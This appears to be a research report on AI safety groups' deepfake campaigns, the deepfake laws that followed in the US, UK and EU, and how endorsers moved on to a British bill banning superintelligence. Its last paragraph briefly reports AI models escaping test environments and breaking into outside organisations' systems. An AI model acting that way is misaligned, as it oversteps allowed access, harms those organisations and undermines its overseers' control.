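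The last reply is that the year was quiet because so many people had given warning. Some evidence partly supports this. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to limit legal and reputational risks. The magician who made the audio for the New Hampshire call said that it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, while the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact notes that the stunt "wasn't repeated". But the authorities punished the consultant under existing rules on telephone calls and elections. If fear of punishment kept the year quiet, this supports enforcing the law more than adopting the new bans that campaigners wanted. Nobody has isolated the effect of the campaigns themselves, and one would expect an absence of fakes whether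 the warnings worked or were wrong.

### Whether the quiet lasted

Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect better technology to make deepfakes more disruptive. They argued that people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and that a crude fake is good enough for that. The hard part for a propagandist is getting a fake in front of people, and they argued that AI does not make this easier.

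Their estimate of a few hundred dollars per fake is less reassuring if someone wants thousands. The campaign group Reset Tech found more than 150 YouTube channels, all created within a year, that promoted hostile and often false stories about Britain's Labour government. The channels posted over 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections*. These figures cover everything the channels posted, so they are not a count of deepfakes. Still, the experts and politicians who spoke to PoliticsHome had stopped worrying about a single decisive clip and were worried about volume.

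In November 2025 the Turing Institute published *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), its review of that year's elections. The review described financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and fakes that fact-checkers found harder to debunk. It also reported that some political parties were making the problem worse, and that people had begun planting false material for chatbots to repeat. These new kinds of misuse do not overturn Stockwell's earlier finding about election results.

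The Irish presidential election of October 2025 came close to what the campaigners had feared. Late on a Tuesday night, three days before the vote, a video appeared that imitated the state broadcaster's nine o'clock news. In it, a familiar presenter announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and a fake Connolly confirmed it. EDMO Ireland, part of a European network that monitors disinformation, called the video the most sophisticated AI fake of the campaign. Connolly won, as The Week's *Believe it when AI see it* reports. The video was convincing and well timed, and it may have cost her votes, but it did not stop her winning.

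That same October, a video falsely showed the British Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, and he was shocked to learn that Meta did not consider the video a breach of its rules. About six MPs from several parties and a few peers began planning amendments to a coming Elections Bill. Emily Darlington, a Labour member of the group, said that neither the Electoral Commission nor the communications regulator Ofcom had a clear duty to deal with fakes of politicians.

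In the most recent poll, taken around the local and devolved elections of May 2026, 30% of adults said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician online. Opinium questioned 2,005 adults for the think tank Demos between 30 April and 6 May. Cooke (2026) reported the result as about 16.5 million people, and Demos spoke of a "democratic emergency". The question covered obvious jokes as well as deceptions, and respondents may have missed convincing fakes or mistaken real clips for false ones. The poll is fair evidence that voters now often come across such material, or believe that they do. *Are deepfakes a threat to democracy?* (Black, 2026) repeated the figures and the alarm, but nobody has yet shown that the fakes changed votes in May.

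### The case against a ban

Three weeks before the UK's 2024 general election, the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank, published *Facing Fakes* by its head of technology, Matthew Feeney. Feeney (2024) argued that the law should judge media by its content, regardless of how it was made. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK General Election* named ControlAI and Ban Deepfakes as campaigns for the kind of outright ban he opposed.

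He had several reasons. A ban would endanger valuable uses of deepfakes. Lawmakers had resisted banning printing, radio, photography and film editing just because they could be abused. Regulators would struggle to define a deepfake. A ban on AI fakes would also miss other fakes, such as one that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Someone edited a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win the election, and cut out the word "not". The edit misled viewers as thoroughly as a cloned voice would have, but the campaigns' ban would not have covered it because it was made without AI.

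Feeney wanted the government to update its laws on false claims, harassment, blackmail and fraud, set up a deepfake taskforce alongside its work on AI safety, and support detection contests and watermarking. He expected harmful fakes to spread whatever Parliament did, partly because British law has limited reach abroad. This also weakens ControlAI's proposal, since a British duty on model developers would be hard to enforce against an anonymous programmer overseas. Miotti and Wasil responded to this problem by targeting the few firms at the top of the supply chain. Feeney's preference for policing content gives up the advantage of having only a few firms to regulate. His forecast was no better than the campaigners'. He wrote that Britain was in its "first deepfake general election" and that deepfakes were spreading rapidly, but the Turing Institute then found only 16 viral cases.

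Existing law was a weaker alternative than he hoped. In June 2024 the Crown Prosecution Service confirmed that political deepfakes could already lead to prosecutions, but the police had not acted on any, according to Good Law Project's *Crown Prosecution Service confirms political deepfakes could be prosecuted* (2024). More than a year later, MPs were still finding that the law did not clearly treat fakes of them as an offence.

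Defenders of free speech object to a ban even if it would work. They argue that a faked clip of a politician is often also a comment on that politician, and that governments should not decide which political comment is too misleading to publish. A rule based on consent would let politicians block clips that attack them, and few would consent to ridicule. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that in 1912, when retouched photographs caused similar alarm, an American bill would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. It died in the Senate. Reason, a libertarian magazine, took up their essay for its conclusion that the demand for false stories matters more than the supply.

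Liability for developers adds to the worry, because a company that cannot tell satire from deception will find it safest to refuse both. Even without such a law, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign. A cautious company would also refuse some useful requests. An Arizona news organisation made deepfakes to teach its audience how easily people can manipulate video, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution.

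The campaigns answered that satire and licensed likenesses would stay legal. The ban would allow the Venezuelan presenters as long as they did not resemble real people. It would also allow a candidate who had lost his voice to speak to Californian voters through a clone of it, since he had consented.

Parodies are harder cases for a ban. During the British campaign, climate activists released a spoof of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* with a deepfake of its presenter, Fiona Bruce, to complain that the election debates had ignored the environment. Stockwell listed it among the ways AI had enriched the democratic process. If Bruce had not agreed to it, its legality under a ban would have depended on whether a reasonable viewer could have taken it for real, perhaps after seeing ten seconds of it on a phone. The maker's intention is not much help in deciding such cases, because many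 of the people behind that year's viral fakes said they were joking. ControlAI's test is at least based on the effect on the viewer. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluation of Deepfakes Proposals in Congress* (2024) depends on consent and mentions harm and deception only as the usual purposes, so read literally it would cover an open parody made without consent.

The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against a ban on election deepfakes, where there is also the least evidence of harm, and much weaker against a ban on sexual deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan treated non-consensual images of people as a real danger, separate from the political falsehoods they were discussing. A ban limited to sexual imagery would also have avoided most of Feeney's objections, but it would have given up the general rule for AI developers that ControlAI hoped to establish.

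### What the quiet elections cost the campaigners

No journalist, legislator or critic appears to have held it against ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute or their allies that deepfakes did little to disrupt the 2024 elections. This is weak evidence that their reputations were unharmed, since a legislator who privately thought less of them would have had no reason to say so. But writers who looked back on the failed forecasts blamed others. UKTN's *Did AI deepfakes actually impact the general election?* (2024) attributes the talk of an "AI election" to politicians, industry groups and the media, and Kapoor and Narayanan's account begins with the World Economic Forum. Oliver Habryka did attack ControlAI, but over its statistics and motives.

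The closest thing to such a criticism is a passage in The Daily Beast about Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor who had warned of existential risk. In late 2023 he criticised people who played down deepfakes. By April 2024 he thought AI would add as little to misinformation as a snowball adds to the ocean. The article presents this as a sensible change of mind and does not use it to discredit his other warnings.

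The safety groups probably escaped blame because so many others had made the same forecast, and because most of their demands concerned sexual imagery and fraud. For the same reasons, they could not have claimed much credit if the forecast had come true. A hostile critic could still point out that GPT-2, the model that first persuaded Connor Leahy that AI might wipe out humanity, is also the first entry in Kapoor and Narayanan's list of false alarms about AI and misinformation. OpenAI held back parts of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse.

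## Did the proposed laws pass?

The United States, Britain and the European Union all adopted laws against deepfakes after the campaigns began, but few of these laws included the supply-chain liability that campaigners hoped would set a precedent for regulating dangerous AI. The laws mainly punish people who make or share sexual deepfakes and require platforms to remove them. Laws in a few places also target tools built to make them.

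### What the institute wanted Congress to change

The Future of Life Institute reviewed eight bills in its paper of 13 May 2024. For four of them, its lawyers drafted wording that would let a victim sue the company behind the AI system. For most of the others, they wanted labels that would make AI output traceable.

The groups did not think labels were enough. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act would have punished people for failing to label deepfakes, so a harmful deepfake with a label would have stayed legal. The bill also exempted government employees acting for public safety or national security.

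The DEFIANCE Act let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, but it gave developers no reason to stop their models producing such images. In its comments on the bill, the institute wanted victims to be able to sue the developer or provider, the person who disclosed the image, or both. It also thought the bill's definition was too broad because it covered pictures altered with ordinary editing software.

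None of the eight became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Three election bills sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar also failed, although a Senate committee had approved them two days after the institute's paper appeared. According to Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024), they would have prohibited deceptive AI content, required labels on some election material and produced voluntary guidelines for election officials.

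### The Take It Down Act

The one federal success was the Take It Down Act, which senators introduced in June 2024, too late for the institute's paper to cover, and President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. For an AI image of an adult, according to the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), prosecutors must show that a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. The first test is close to the campaigners' own definition of a deepfake. The Act does not make it a crime merely to create such an image.

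Platforms had an extra year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that enforces this duty, reminded 15 large companies of it before that date (FTC, 2026).

Grande (2026) reported in *FTC Targets AI 'Nudify' Apps Under Revenge Porn Law* that the next day the agency wrote to a dozen companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In its template for the warning letters (2026), the FTC treated each recipient as a platform rather than as a toolmaker, and the violation it named was failing to give people a way to request removal. A company could have answered that complaint by adding a request form and kept selling the tool, although the agency also reminded recipients of its wider powers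 against unfair business practices. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

The criminal part of the law has been used more forcefully. In September 2026 a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His crimes also involved real sexual images and threats of violence against many victims, so the sentence was not for deepfakes alone.

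The agency's chairman credited Melania Trump with the law. The safety groups' coalition had asked for a much wider law in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described the coalition's aim as liability for everyone involved, including "AI system developers and deployers". The Act places no duty on a company for building an AI model.

### How NO FAKES came to protect general models

The NO FAKES Act would create a property right in a person's voice and likeness that could last up to 70 years after death. Its sponsors introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June, as Manfredi (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*. Three Republicans raised free speech concerns, and Ted Cruz wanted protection for political satire. In late November the head of the talent agency CAA was still urging Congress to pass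 the bill, according to TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*.

Under the NO FAKES Act, anyone who knowingly distributed an unauthorised replica could be sued, as could a platform that kept one up after receiving notice. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) put platforms' liability at up to $750,000 per work. The 2023 version also covered people who only produced a replica, but the new version does not.

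As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would make a product unlawful only if it is primarily designed to copy particular people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A separate clause would protect the makers of all other products from liability for replicas that their users distribute.

The institute had wanted nearly the opposite. Its lawyers thought the 2023 version might already cover model developers and asked the sponsors to make that explicit. The sponsors instead adopted a version of the "primary purpose" test that the institute had criticised in the NO AI FRAUD Act. Most Americans polled on the question would have held ElevenLabs liable for the fake Biden call, but this bill would probably protect a voice-cloning service designed for customers who have permission.

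An earlier draft showed the same tendency. The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* found that the draft's changes would largely shield companies like Google and YouTube and "protect AI software designers".

OpenAI, YouTube, IBM and TikTok endorsed the revised NO FAKES Act, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was "all in". The endorsers named in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) include no AI safety group. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA is the only named member of the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes among them. The bill would require little of developers of general models and would override future state laws on digital replicas, which is reason enough for an AI company to support it. The union could get the protection its members needed without any rule for developers,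 so it had no obvious reason to insist on one.

### DEFIANCE and the question of who is to blame

The Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously twice, in 2024 and on 13 January 2026, but the House has never voted on it. The bill would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those who make, share, request or keep them, though in some cases only if the defendant meant to share the image. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

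The sponsors left out the institute's amendment, and one of them treated the omission as an advantage. Representative Laurel Lee, a Republican, told reporters that the bill "is not a cause of action against a tech company" (Roll Call, *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill*, 2026). She added that it did not change Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

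She said this days after an outcry over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had been generating sexual images of women and children on X. This seems an especially strong case for supply-chain liability, because xAI built the model, ran it, and was tied to the platform where the images appeared. But Representative Nancy Mace, who had just had such an image of herself taken down, blamed "the human who's prompting the technology", Garcia reports in *AOC's bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*.

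OpenAI also endorsed this bill in June 2026, the first AI company to do so, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*, which cited a CNBC report. By November the House version had 35 co-sponsors from each party. The campaigner Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol that month and said 83 of the 156 women in Congress had sexual deepfakes online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. The figure came from her own team, and she is head of advocacy at a company that finds and removes such images. Speaker Mike Johnson said in January that he supported the bill, but he had not scheduled a vote by early December. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warned that supporters would have to start again if the House's term ended without a vote.

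The Senate's votes support Leahy's belief that deepfakes would unite politicians, but senators voted to let victims sue people other than AI companies. Polls showed broad support for making AI companies liable, though almost none of the bills that advanced would have done so.

### California's election laws

California tried to regulate election deepfakes directly. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills sponsored by the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of the good-government group California Common Cause:

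- AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who knowingly distributed deceptive AI content about a candidate in the months around an election.
- AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content.
- AB 2355 required political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements.

Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged AB 2839 and AB 2655. AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a label in lettering as large as any other text in the video, and on his video that label would have filled the screen. Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024, two weeks after Newsom signed it. In August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment and held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655. AB 2355 was not part of the case.

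These rulings support the free-speech objection to a ban on political deepfakes. Kohls's video was a hard case for such a ban because viewers could plainly take it as a joke, yet the law still burdened it. The rulings do not settle whether a state could make a model developer liable, because none of the three laws tried to.

A later California law came closer to the campaigners' idea, though it covered only sexual deepfakes. Under AB 621, adopted in October 2025, victims can sue companies that keep supplying services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what it does. These companies could include firms that rent out servers, which legislators elsewhere ignored.

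### Britain

Parliament created Britain's offence of sharing fake intimate images in the Online Safety Act of 2023, so the 2024 campaigns did not bring it about. The offence took effect on 31 January 2024, the same day that ControlAI published its policy post.

The offence of creating sexual deepfakes is more closely connected to ControlAI's campaign. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer who had endorsed the group's deepfake statement, introduced a Private Member's Bill in September 2024 to punish people who create or solicit sexual images of someone without consent. An earlier government plan for a creation offence had lapsed when the general election was called. Her bill did not become law, but she sought the same change through amendments to a government data bill. That bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create, or ask someone to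 create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Ministers brought the offence into force in February 2026, after the Grok scandal, during which Keir Starmer had promised "fast action" against the images.

Owen's endorsement is the documented link between a safety group and this law. It shows that she shared ControlAI's aim, but not that ControlAI shaped her bill, which had a different design and applied the offence only to users, not developers.

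A clause in the government's Crime and Policing Bill made it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI system designed to generate child sexual abuse material. In January 2026 ministers said they would use the same bill to outlaw nudification tools. Banning tools designed for these purposes partly addresses Miotti and Wasil's objection to offences that depend on the toolmaker's intention, but it does not cover general image models, which most people would use for something else.

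Political deepfakes have received less attention. A 1983 Act already prohibits false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, which might cover a faked insult but not a faked promise to cut pensions. The amendments that MPs and peers planned after the false video of George Freeman concern platforms and regulators more than the companies that make the models.

### The European Union

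The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure. It set 2 August 2026 as the date from which anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, with a lighter duty for obviously artistic or satirical work. Its definition of a deepfake includes places and events as well as people, so it would cover the faked missile launch that Hamza Chaudhry imagined, but someone trying to start a war would not label the footage. Companies that supply image, audio or video generators must also ensure that the output carries a mark that software can detect. That duty does apply to developers, and it resembles the institute's proposal for tracing fakes, but a developer can comply fully while its model produces sexual images.

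Negotiators had settled most of the EU AI Act by December 2023, before the deepfake campaigns were under way. ControlAI's lobbying on the Act that autumn was about foundation models.

The EU also adopted a stronger measure in 2026, in an amending law called the Omnibus. From 2 December it prohibits AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) described it as a ban on nudifier applications, but it may also cover general image generators. The European Parliament's negotiating position in March 2026 exempted systems with effective safeguards against users making such images. A dedicated nudifier could hardly have such safeguards, so the exemption makes sense only if the ban was also aimed at general image generators. If regulators read it that way, a developer's legal position will depend on its precautions, much as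 Miotti and Wasil proposed. Fines for prohibited systems under the AI Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Tsalidis hoped the separate directive on violence against women would make developers liable for aiding the publication of sexual deepfakes. Member states have until June 2027 to write the directive into national law, and her argument can't be tested in court until a state has done so and a prosecutor is willing to try it.

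### Where liability landed

| Measure and status | People who make fakes | People who share them | Platforms | Suppliers of dedicated tools | Developers of general models | Computing providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, in force | No | Crime | Must remove in 48 hours | Only if they also count as platforms | No | No |
| US NO FAKES Act, through committee | No | Can be sued | Can be sued after notice | Can be sued | Protected | No |
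| US DEFIANCE Act, through the Senate only | Can be sued | Can be sued | No | No | No | No |
| California's 2024 election laws, two of three struck down | No | Could be sued; committees must label adverts | Had to block or label | No | No | No |
| California AB 621, adopted 2025 | Can be sued | Can be sued | After notice | Can be sued | No | After notice |
| UK sharing offence, in force | No | Crime | Must remove | No | No | No |
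| UK creation offence, in force | Crime | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK action on tools, Crime and Policing Bill | No | No | No | Crime | No | No |
| EU disclosure rules | Must disclose | No | No | Must mark output | Must mark output | No |
| EU ban, from 2 December 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Possibly, without safeguards | No |

Of these ten measures, only the EU's disclosure rules clearly put a duty on developers of general models, who must mark their models' output. The EU ban may also require them to prevent misuse. No American or British measure imposes either duty, and NO FAKES would write the opposite principle into federal law. So none of the measures outside the EU sets the precedent that Miotti and Wasil hoped for.

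### Whether a ban on tools is itself a precedent

Campaigners could reply that a ban on a tool is a useful precedent too, and in one respect a better one than liability for negligence. A ban applies before a product goes on sale, and nobody has to trace an image or prove a loss. By adding sexual deepfakes to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, the EU also showed that legislators can extend that list within months in response to a scandal. Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence, such as the one proposed in a bill now before the British Parliament, can cite both points.

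Governments also acted against Grok, a general system. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after X offered or introduced safeguards. This is a small example of what Leahy wanted to prove, that a state can make an AI company change its product. Regulators did this with an order and a threat to the company's market, without a new deepfake law.

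Nudification tools were easier to ban than advanced AI would be. Hardly anyone defends them, and a country that outlaws them gives up nothing it values, whereas banning advanced AI would mean giving up large benefits to avoid the danger. The British offences and the NO FAKES Act also define a forbidden tool by what it is designed for, and a developer of general systems can truthfully say that its model was not designed for that purpose. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to define the forbidden system by what it could do, whatever its makers intended. Among the deepfake laws, only the EU ban, on its broader reading, comes close to doing this.

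## Did the British legislators move on to superintelligence?

Twenty-two British politicians endorsed ControlAI's 2024 deepfake statement and later signed the statement on superintelligence, including Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the superintelligence bill in September 2026. They are a third of everyone who endorsed the deepfake statement, and nearly half of those still in a legislature after the general election of July 2024. Other legislators signed the superintelligence statement at a far lower rate. But some of the 22 would probably have signed it without the deepfake campaign, and most of its signatures came from politicians who had never endorsed the deepfake statement.

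### The two lists, name by name

ControlAI published 63 names on its deepfake list, one fewer than the 64 it claimed. They were 41 MPs, 11 peers and 11 members of the devolved legislatures. By 16 May 2026 it had published 120 names under the superintelligence statement, excluding a duplicate entry for Kim Johnson. They were 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members. ControlAI had reported 125 signatories on 5 May, also including 32 devolved members, so the five missing names must belong to MPs or peers.

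By this reference's own count, 22 people are on both lists:

- MPs: Dawn Butler, Bambos Charalambous, Kim Johnson, Afzal Khan, Ben Lake, Rachael Maskell, John McDonnell, Bell Ribeiro-Addy, Alex Sobel and Nadia Whittome
- Peers: Browne, Clement-Jones, Fairfax, Foster, Haskel, Kidron and Knight
- Devolved members: Mike Hedges and Peredur Owen Griffiths in Wales, Pauline McNeill and Kevin Stewart in Scotland, and Sinéad McLaughlin in Northern Ireland

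Of the 63 legislators, 22 signed the later statement, or 35%. But 14 of the 41 MPs lost their seats or stood down in July 2024, before ControlAI asked anyone to sign it. They were Paul Blomfield, Robert Buckland, Miriam Cates, Dehenna Davison, Martyn Day, Allan Dorans, Flick Drummond, Marion Fellows, Anna Firth, Patricia Gibson, Carol Monaghan, Angela Richardson, Alison Thewliss and Mick Whitley. Harriet Harman moved to the Lords and Alex Easton from the Northern Ireland Assembly to the Commons, so both could still have signed. Of the 49 who remained in a legislature, 22 signed, or 45%.

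There were about 1,730 legislators: 650 MPs, roughly 800 peers, 129 members of the Scottish Parliament, 60 of the Welsh Senedd (before it expanded in May 2026) and 90 of the Northern Ireland Assembly. The 120 signatories are 7% of them. The size of the Lords changes often, but a hundred more or fewer peers would change that figure by less than half a point. lgonza and a co-author put the share at 8.9%, which implies a total of about 1,400. That is too few to include the devolved legislatures, although 32 of their 125 signatories sat in them.

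The table leaves the deepfake endorsers out of the comparison group. It counts people by where they sat when they endorsed the deepfake statement.

| Legislature | Endorsed the deepfake statement | Still in office after July 2024 | Signed the superintelligence statement | Rate among those still in office | Rate among everyone else there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 41 | 27 | 10 | 37% | 5% |
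| Lords | 11 | 11 | 7 | 64% | 5% |
| Devolved legislatures | 11 | 11 | 5 | 45% | 10% |
| All | 63 | 49 | 22 | 45% | 6% |

Each group of 11 is too small for its rate to mean much, but the overall gap is wide. If the 49 had signed at the same rate as their colleagues, about three would have signed, not 22. If any of the five unpublished names belong to endorsers, the gap would be wider.

So carry-over from the deepfake campaign could account for at most about 19 signatures, and only if nothing else set the endorsers apart. Ninety-eight signatories, 82% of the total, had not endorsed the deepfake statement. Twenty of the 44 MPs could not have done so, because they entered or returned to the Commons at the 2024 election.

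### Why the same people might have signed twice

Several of the peers had an interest in the subject independent of ControlAI. Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI and, according to Big Innovation Centre (2024), helped chair its meeting on deepfakes in March 2024. He is also a paid consultant on AI regulation to the law firm DLA Piper, as he declared to the Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). Lord Browne is a former defence secretary. Baroness Kidron has campaigned for years on children's safety online.

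Lord Fairfax opened a debate on the risks of AI systems in January 2026. A hereditary peer, apparently Fairfax himself, said he had first raised the subject in the Lords in his twenties, after reading *The Silicon Idol*. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), he asked the government to recognise that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban. If he had been worried for decades, a campaign about deepfakes is unlikely to have led him to those demands.

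Excluding those four peers, 18 of the remaining 45 endorsers (40%) signed the later statement. This is still nearly seven times the rate among other legislators, so known specialists explain only a little of the gap.

Some politicians may be more willing than others to sign up to campaigns. Several of the ten MPs are backbenchers on the Labour left, who often do. Richard Burgon and Paula Barker, from the same wing of the party, endorsed the deepfake statement but not the later one, so this habit does not explain everything. A better test would compare the 49 with the supporters of an unrelated campaign that also recruited by email, but nobody seems to have done this. Without that comparison, the 45% is an upper limit on what the deepfake campaign contributed.

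Several legislators who endorsed a ban on deepfakes did not sign the later call for rules on superintelligence. They include Harman and Jess Phillips, both known for their work on women's rights; Caroline Nokes and Sarah Owen, who have each chaired the Commons committee on women and equalities; and Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, who pressed hardest for an offence of creating sexual deepfakes. Phillips and Stephen Timms became ministers in July 2024, and ministers cannot normally sign a call for laws that the government has not proposed. The others were free to sign, but they probably endorsed a ban on deepfakes because of the abuse of women, which gave them no particular reason to support rules on superintelligence.

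Scotland is an exception. Kevin Stewart and Pauline McNeill both signed the superintelligence statement, although McNeill's deepfake motion had dealt only with the abuse of women.

Politicians could also worry about superintelligence without favouring a deepfake ban. Viscount Camrose, then a minister, told the Lords in May 2024 that the government was not considering a ban on off-the-shelf AI software that can make deepfakes, although it might act against more specialised tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Deepfakes* (2024). He later signed the superintelligence statement, and by December 2025 he wanted binding global rules, with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

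Signing both statements did not always mean that superintelligence had become a politician's main concern. In the January debate, Baroness Foster, who signed both, spoke about the effect of chatbots on children. Baroness Cass, who had not endorsed the deepfake statement, shared that concern but said she was "even more worried" about superintelligence. She feared that less than five years remained to act, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

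Endorsers of the deepfake statement do stand out among the signatories who did more than sign. Fairfax opened the Lords debate, Browne and Lord Goldsmith (who had not endorsed the deepfake statement) were the two leading figures in a public appeal to the government in December 2025, and McDonnell co-sponsored Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdowns. The deepfake campaign may have mattered more for the few active allies it found than for the number of signatures. But Fairfax and Browne are among the people most likely to have become involved without it.

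### Did ControlAI start with no contacts?

lgonza and the co-author wrote that ControlAI's outreach started "from zero contacts in December 2024", with no insider help whatsoever. Yet at least 49 of the politicians who had endorsed its deepfake statement were still in office that December.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI claimed only that it had "no insider contacts" in Parliament when it began systematic briefings in November 2024. An insider contact would be a friend or former colleague who could make introductions, whereas the politicians who endorsed the deepfake campaign may have done no more than answer an email. The claim is compatible with their endorsements if ControlAI knew them only slightly.

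The most likely explanation is that the claim became exaggerated as people repeated it. lgonza and the co-author, who got much of their data from ControlAI, may have taken "no insider contacts" to mean no contacts at all. It is also possible that the people who ran the deepfake campaign had left or moved to other work by the time García Martínez and her colleagues began their briefings, which would have made the list less useful to them. No public source confirms this.

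Ten of the first 30 people on the later list had also endorsed the deepfake statement, compared with six and five in the next two groups of 30 and one in the last group. The list gives no dates, but if it runs roughly in the order in which people signed, this suggests that the earlier supporters were useful. ControlAI may have approached them first, or they may have needed less persuading. García Martínez also began by looking for politicians interested in AI, and the earlier supporters would have been obvious candidates.

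lgonza and the co-author listed six advantages that other campaigns had at launch, including prior relationships, and credited ControlAI with none. They calculated that its later campaign recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly ahead of the People's Pledge with its 87 MPs. Without the 22 earlier supporters, ControlAI's rate falls to about 77 a year, which is still fast for a small group with an unfamiliar subject. Excluding all 22 is also harsh, since each of them had to agree to a different and more alarming statement.

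### Sobel's amendment and bill

Sobel is the clearest case of a politician who moved from one campaign to the other. He endorsed the deepfake statement and signed the superintelligence statement, and by December 2025 he was calling for stronger measures than those in the superintelligence statement. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published by LabourList, he proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as the regulator. He had also signed an international open letter calling for a prohibition.

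The emergency shutdown power in Sobel's March 2026 amendment would have applied where there was a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". He told *The Telegraph* that a superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

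The Commons did not add the power to the bill, and in July Sobel urged the Lords to take it up. Peers then proposed their own amendments, but the government rejected the idea. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary website, the Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing systems elsewhere.

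On 8 September, Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, to introduce his bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international prohibition. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and technologies that could contribute to building such systems.

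Under the bill's definition of superintelligence, the ban would cover any system that could seriously damage the country's security by sidelining or defeating the human authorities responsible for protecting it. A regulator would struggle to show that an unfinished system would have these abilities, so in practice much would depend on the rules for precursors.

The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November 2026, but it is unclear whether MPs debated it that day. Private members' bills rarely become law, and according to a second commentary on Mondaq, this one was unlikely to get much further without the government's support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel introduced the bill that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures on risks to national security.

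Sobel's path does not prove that the deepfake campaign led him to the bill. In his LabourList article he cited warnings from company heads and Labour's manifesto promise to regulate the most powerful models. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* he cited a hacking incident caused by OpenAI's systems. Neither article mentions deepfakes. ControlAI also had other possible sponsors, since 11 MPs had co-sponsored his amendment. Two of them, McDonnell and the Conservative Desmond Swayne, had signed the superintelligence statement, and Swayne had never endorsed the deepfake one. ControlAI would probably have found someone else to introduce its bill, though perhaps not someone who had worked with it for so long.

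### Briefings, incidents and the letter to Burnham

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, apparently because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. On 8 September, the day Sobel introduced his bill, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building superintelligence thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

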